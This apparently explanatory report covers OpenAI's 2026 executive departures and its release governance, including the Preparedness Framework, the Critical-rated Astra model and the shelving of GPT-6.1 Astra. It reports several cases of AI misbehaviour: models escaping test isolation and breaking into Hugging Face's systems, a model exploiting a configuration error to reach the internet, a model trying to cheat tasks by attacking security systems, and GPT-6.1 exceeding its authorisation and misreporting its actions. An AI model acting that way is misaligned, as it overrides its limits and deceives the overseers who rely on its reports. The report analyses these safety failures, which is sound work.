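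In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson attacked iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of learning from each release. He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Simo had described much the same method when explaining how OpenAI dealt with mental health. Robinson thought that AI companies should work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collected these passages from TechCrunch's report.

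He also explained why he hadn't stayed to change things. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider large changes, and that he had concluded stronger incentives for safety must come from outside the company. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. A week later he repeated the charge of a broken culture in a radio interview (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

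OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. OpenAI was also tightening security where it researches and tests models, training them to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

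The company had some evidence for this. It had recently cancelled a model and stopped training its most advanced ones, which answers the charge that it never slows down. But most of the other measures are improvements made after a failure, which is the pattern Robinson was criticising. Pusateri's statement also did not address the pace of launches or the lack of staff from industries where accidents kill people. Robinson's analogy is weak because engineers have learned a good deal about how reactors fail from decades of study, and nobody has comparable experience with AI agents. He acknowledged part of this difficulty when he called the industry's ways of measuring how well AI matches human values "coarse".

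OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to reports that Bot Mutiny cited. TechCrunch reported no link between those dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

### A planned change before the IPO

Axios attributed the summer's changes more to strategy than to the usual competition for AI staff. Its source said Brockman was building a leadership team that he hoped would take OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses. That explanation fits five of the 15 exits well, because OpenAI closed or broke up what Weil and Peebles ran, merged Heidecke's post into another, divided Malone's work and replaced Dresser. It partly fits Lightcap's exit, because he had already lost his operating job. But Simo had presented that move in a memo as making use of his strengths, calling him "our go-to for complex deals and investments across the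 company", as Axios reported in April.

The claim by another Axios source that OpenAI was clearing out "underperforming leadership" is harder to test. Revenue grew by more than 20% in July, and by 32% among corporate customers, according to internal messages described in TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026). Such growth would be unusual under a failing sales chief. But the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was behind Anthropic's, so Dresser could have increased sales quickly and still fallen short of what Brockman wanted.

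A plan does not explain the departures of people who became ill, wanted to be with their families or resigned in protest. Nor does it easily explain those of Zoph and Voss, who had joined only that year and sold to businesses, the work OpenAI most wanted to expand. A company carrying out a careful plan would not normally hire sales leaders in the spring and lose them by the end of the summer.

### A warning sign

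Hayden Field argued the opposite on The Verge's podcast. Her sources, who study how technology companies go public, told her that changes among top executives are normal before an IPO. But they found it unusual that so many had left in so short a time, because companies know that this looks bad to investors. In August, Lightcap and Dresser announced their exits within two days of each other.

Field suspected that some of the leavers were cashing out. That is plausible for Lightcap, who had eight years to accumulate shares, but a poor explanation for Dresser, who may have forfeited substantial pay by leaving within a year, according to TechCentral.ie. Critics and former employees instead blamed a "pressure cooker" culture of rapid hiring and firing. The table gives this some support, since Zoph (in his second stint), Bakalar, Dresser, Voss and Simo all left within a year of joining. Only Simo's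 short stay has a clear explanation, which is her illness.

Outlook Business also reported that some investors were worried about the pace of the exits. It's less clear that they had reason to be. Rouch's cancer isn't evidence that the company is badly run, and closing Sora removed a costly product that was losing users. A departure also isn't always a loss to OpenAI, since a new revenue chief might do better than the old one. The safety exits are a more serious warning, but they concern whether OpenAI can control what it builds, which also matters to people who aren't investors.

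### Women's hold on senior posts

Hinchliffe argued in Fortune, the day after Simo stepped down, that the news showed how weak women's hold on power still was. Part of her case rested on the view of the philanthropist Melinda French Gates that women cannot use their full power without their health, and that they often suffer poor health in midlife, when their careers should be at their height. Simo also has endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. French Gates had told Hinchliffe in May that it was "just tragic" to lose both Simo and Rouch from the top of the technology industry.

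Hinchliffe also drew on a remark by Jane Stevenson of the recruitment firm Korn Ferry about a woman who had dropped out of the race to lead the bank JPMorgan. Stevenson said that such losses happen to men every day but matter more when few other women are in contention. Hinchliffe applied this to OpenAI and named Friar among its other important women, along with Dresser, who left five weeks later.

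The departures do not clearly show that women left OpenAI at a higher rate than men. Six of the 15 people in the table are women, or seven of 16 with Simo. In August 2025 The Verge named four women (including Simo) and three men as the leaders of Simo's side of the company. A year later, none of the men and only one of the women, Friar, still held a senior post. That group is far too small for a comparison of rates.

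Stevenson's point still holds, because it is about who replaces the executives who leave. Most of Simo's work went to Brockman, Dresser's post went to Rajic, and a man stood in for Rouch. Within five months, three of the most powerful jobs held by women at OpenAI went entirely or mostly to men.

Hinchliffe's conclusion that Simo would have had the support to stay "if the world were built to keep women in power" is less convincing. Facebook had offered Simo a year off, and OpenAI held her job open for three months, but she had no treatment that worked. Hinchliffe's better argument is that a man might have taken the year at Facebook, confident that an equally good job would be waiting for him. Simo's own explanation, that she had learned to seize rare opportunities, fits this, although she attributed the habit to growing up in a small town, not to being a woman.

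### What would count as unusual turnover

Journalists' counts of the exits are not comparable, and they depend mainly on how senior someone must be to be included. 智东西 found at least 11 between April and mid-July, including the Stargate leaders. The Next Web counted only seven departures or replacements from April to late August. Business Insider counted 13 for the year up to 21 August, and TechRadar counted Malone as the fourteenth, while noting that he ranked below most of the others.

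Thirteen exits by 21 August would make about 20 in a full year, compared with the 12 or more that The Next Web counted for 2025. Most of the apparent increase could come from OpenAI's growth. Its workforce rose by about half between Simo's appointment and March 2026. If the number of senior posts grew as fast, 12 exits in 2025 would correspond to 18 in 2026 with no change in the rate at which people left. The rest of the increase could come from the different ways of counting.

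A fair test would start from a fixed list of posts, such as everyone who reports to Altman and everyone who reports to them. It would then measure the share of people in those posts who left each year, how many of those who left had been there for less than 12 months, and how many OpenAI dismissed. The same figures for other technology companies in the year before they went public would show whether OpenAI's were high. The test should also count safety posts separately, because a company could lose all its safety staff while keeping its managers in other areas, such as sales.

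If OpenAI went public, it would have to follow the rule that American public companies disclose the departure of their most senior officers within four business days. That rule would cover a chief financial officer, but probably not a head of ethics or the person who leads the writing of the safety reports.

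## Who decides whether OpenAI releases a model

Sam Altman, or someone he chooses, decides whether OpenAI releases a model. A group of employees advises him on the most severe risks, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can stop the release. Simo had no formal part in this procedure, but as head of AGI deployment she had much influence over what OpenAI launched and when.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure. Its second version dates from 15 April 2025, about three weeks before the company announced Simo's appointment. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The company promised in August to revise the framework, but on 1 September it was still applying the second version's thresholds.

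### What the framework covers

The framework deals only with "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most of the harms Simo dealt with, such as a chatbot's effect on a teenager in distress, fall far below that level. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability and has set two thresholds for each.

| Capability | High | Critical |
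|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
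| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would | Works as a superhuman AI researcher, or for several months produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for the High level but none for the Critical level. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until the company has worked out what the safeguards should be.

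### From test results to a recommendation

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every new frontier model, on powerful agents that only employees will use, and on existing models with significant new features. To estimate the most an attacker could get out of a model, testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because people often find better ways to use a model later.

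The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group considers the test scores, but they don't determine its decision. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory experiments or attacks by human experts.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic model risks, but OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson said in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the research leaders for all three areas reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Jain now leads Safety Systems, which Johannes Heidecke led until July.

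Staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, for a model that has crossed a threshold. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. To prevent harm by malicious users, OpenAI can train the model to refuse, monitor how people use it, or give access only to customers it trusts. For harm the model might cause on its own, OpenAI needs evidence that the model reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch it if it didn't, or that it lacks the access to do damage.

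The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release. It is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

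### The chief executive's decision

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. That person makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk.

The Safety Advisory Group is weaker than its place in the procedure suggests. Leadership appoints its chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without consulting the group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". The framework does not name the group's members. Sandhini Agarwal led the group in April 2025, but the post is supposed to rotate, and she left OpenAI in July 2026.

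OpenAI documents the group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so an executive who overruled the group probably could not keep that secret inside the company for long. The company also promises to publish its reasons for major releases.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee oversees release decisions for the board. Altman was initially a member but left in September 2024, so he no longer helps supervise his own decisions there. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

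OpenAI agreed to strengthen the committee in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its reorganisation. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Under these agreements, the committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI. It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The for-profit Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

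This is significant formal power, since the committee can act without waiting for the full board or showing that anyone broke a rule. But it relies on OpenAI's executives for most of its information, and nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. The public can't tell how the committee uses its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

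### Where the head of deployment stood

The framework assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group and its chair, the leader of the safety organisation, the CEO and the board. It does not mention a head of deployment, products or Applications. Altman, the CEO, could have designated Simo to make release decisions, but the framework does not name a designate and there is no public sign that he chose her.

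OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it complies with new laws, doesn't mention Simo's post either. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI governs deployment. It also lists who may propose changes to its own text, including the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. Simo could have proposed a change only as part of "executive leadership", the last entry on the list.

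Someone in her position could still influence a release without having the authority to approve it. She decided which products a new model would go into, and once a product has a launch date, anyone who wants another month of testing has to argue for a delay. The pace of launches has also affected the tests. OpenAI said in the framework that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up, which is one reason it relies so much on automated ones.

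Simo had the most say over launches that carried no risk of mass casualties, such as ChatGPT's "adult mode", to which the framework did not apply. Greg Brockman now has this influence because he runs both products and sales. He has no more formal say over a release than Simo had, unless Altman designates him.

### The first Critical model

Two events tested the procedure in the two months after Simo stepped down. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in an internal security test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Under its policy, the company treats a model as having crossed a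 threshold when it can't rule this out.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

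OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra but continued the parts that met its new security rules. It is debatable whether this partial pause met the framework's requirement to halt development. If the new rules counted as the missing Critical safeguards, the company complied, but it had written them within weeks and under pressure. In April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

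On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that rating. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model OpenAI had released in July. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

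The company nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient for release. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

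OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and Codex in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain explained that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More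 Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The two faults are worse together than either is alone, because a user who relies on the model's report may never learn that it exceeded its instructions.

Neither fault is one of the framework's thresholds, which concern what a model can do, not how it tends to behave. Behaviour matters at the next stage, when OpenAI has to show that the model itself won't cause severe harm. GPT-6.1 was presumably about as capable of cyberattacks as GPT-6, so OpenAI needed equally good evidence that it wouldn't cause such harm, but the evidence was weaker.

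Jain spoke for the company but did not necessarily make the decision, which under the framework belonged to Altman or his designate. Still, the person who explained why a product would miss its launch date was a safety executive, and she cited test results.

The decision shows that poor safety results could still stop a scheduled launch after Brockman had taken over from Simo. But OpenAI lost relatively little by giving up this launch. Customers already had a very strong model in GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for less than a month, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

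OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the day Simo stepped down, despite the model's worrying misaligned behaviour. Less than twelve weeks later, a similar kind of finding stopped GPT-6.1. The faults may not have been equally serious, but OpenAI had also begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training after the Hugging Face incident. That stricter requirement explains the different outcomes better than the change of executives does, particularly as Simo had been on leave for three months when GPT-5.6 came out.

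OpenAI has since added checks well before public release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter evidence requirements slow its releases. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

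On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. It said it was working on a framework for this. If it follows through, some of the most important decisions about a model will come months before anyone sets a launch date.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not make it. A company with that power could also choose to release a dangerous model. OpenAI partly agrees, since it has asked governments to strengthen public institutions that could evaluate models before release. A government that found a model dangerous would still need the legal power to stop its release.

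### What the law requires when leaders change

None of the main rules on AI safety or company disclosure obliged OpenAI to notify anyone that Simo was stepping down.

| Rule | What it requires | Did it apply to OpenAI in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, including internal governance practices; publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days | Yes, since January 2026 |
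| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Define who is responsible for managing systemic risks at each level of the organisation, and give them adequate resources | Yes, because OpenAI had signed it |
| US securities rules, Form 8-K | Report the departure of certain senior officers within four business days | No, because OpenAI was not a listed company |

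SB 53 does not require a company to name the executives who carry out its framework or to report when one leaves. It does affect releases, because a large developer must follow the framework it has published. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are above acceptable levels. If OpenAI released a model it had judged too risky, it could be breaking California law. This partly answers Jackson's objection, but OpenAI still decides what is acceptable. It also describes most of its risk levels for loss of control, the category closest to GPT-6.1's faults, as "exploratory".

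New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Amendments in 2026 rewrote the act to resemble California's law.

The EU code sets out roles in the most detail, separating oversight of systemic risk, day-to-day responsibility for it, support and monitoring, and independent assurance. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run core activities that could create the risk, such as research or product development. This condition matters for OpenAI because it moved its safety teams into the research organisation in March 2026.

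In its public document, OpenAI assigns responsibility to companies rather than individual executives. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The public document only summarizes the framework OpenAI maintains under the code, so the full version may name specific positions.

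If OpenAI had been listed, securities rules would probably have required it to report that Simo was leaving her post and when, but not why. The rules cover a company's chief executive, president and heads of finance, accounting and operations, and its "named executive officers", who usually include the three highest-paid executives after the chief executive and the finance chief. OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft for its share sale, but this did not trigger the reporting duty.

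In November 2026, California sued both the Foundation and the Group under its older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, over the Hugging Face incident and other escapes by AI agents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state wants a court to order better safeguards and monitoring. If it wins, a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models long before Altman has to decide whether to release them.
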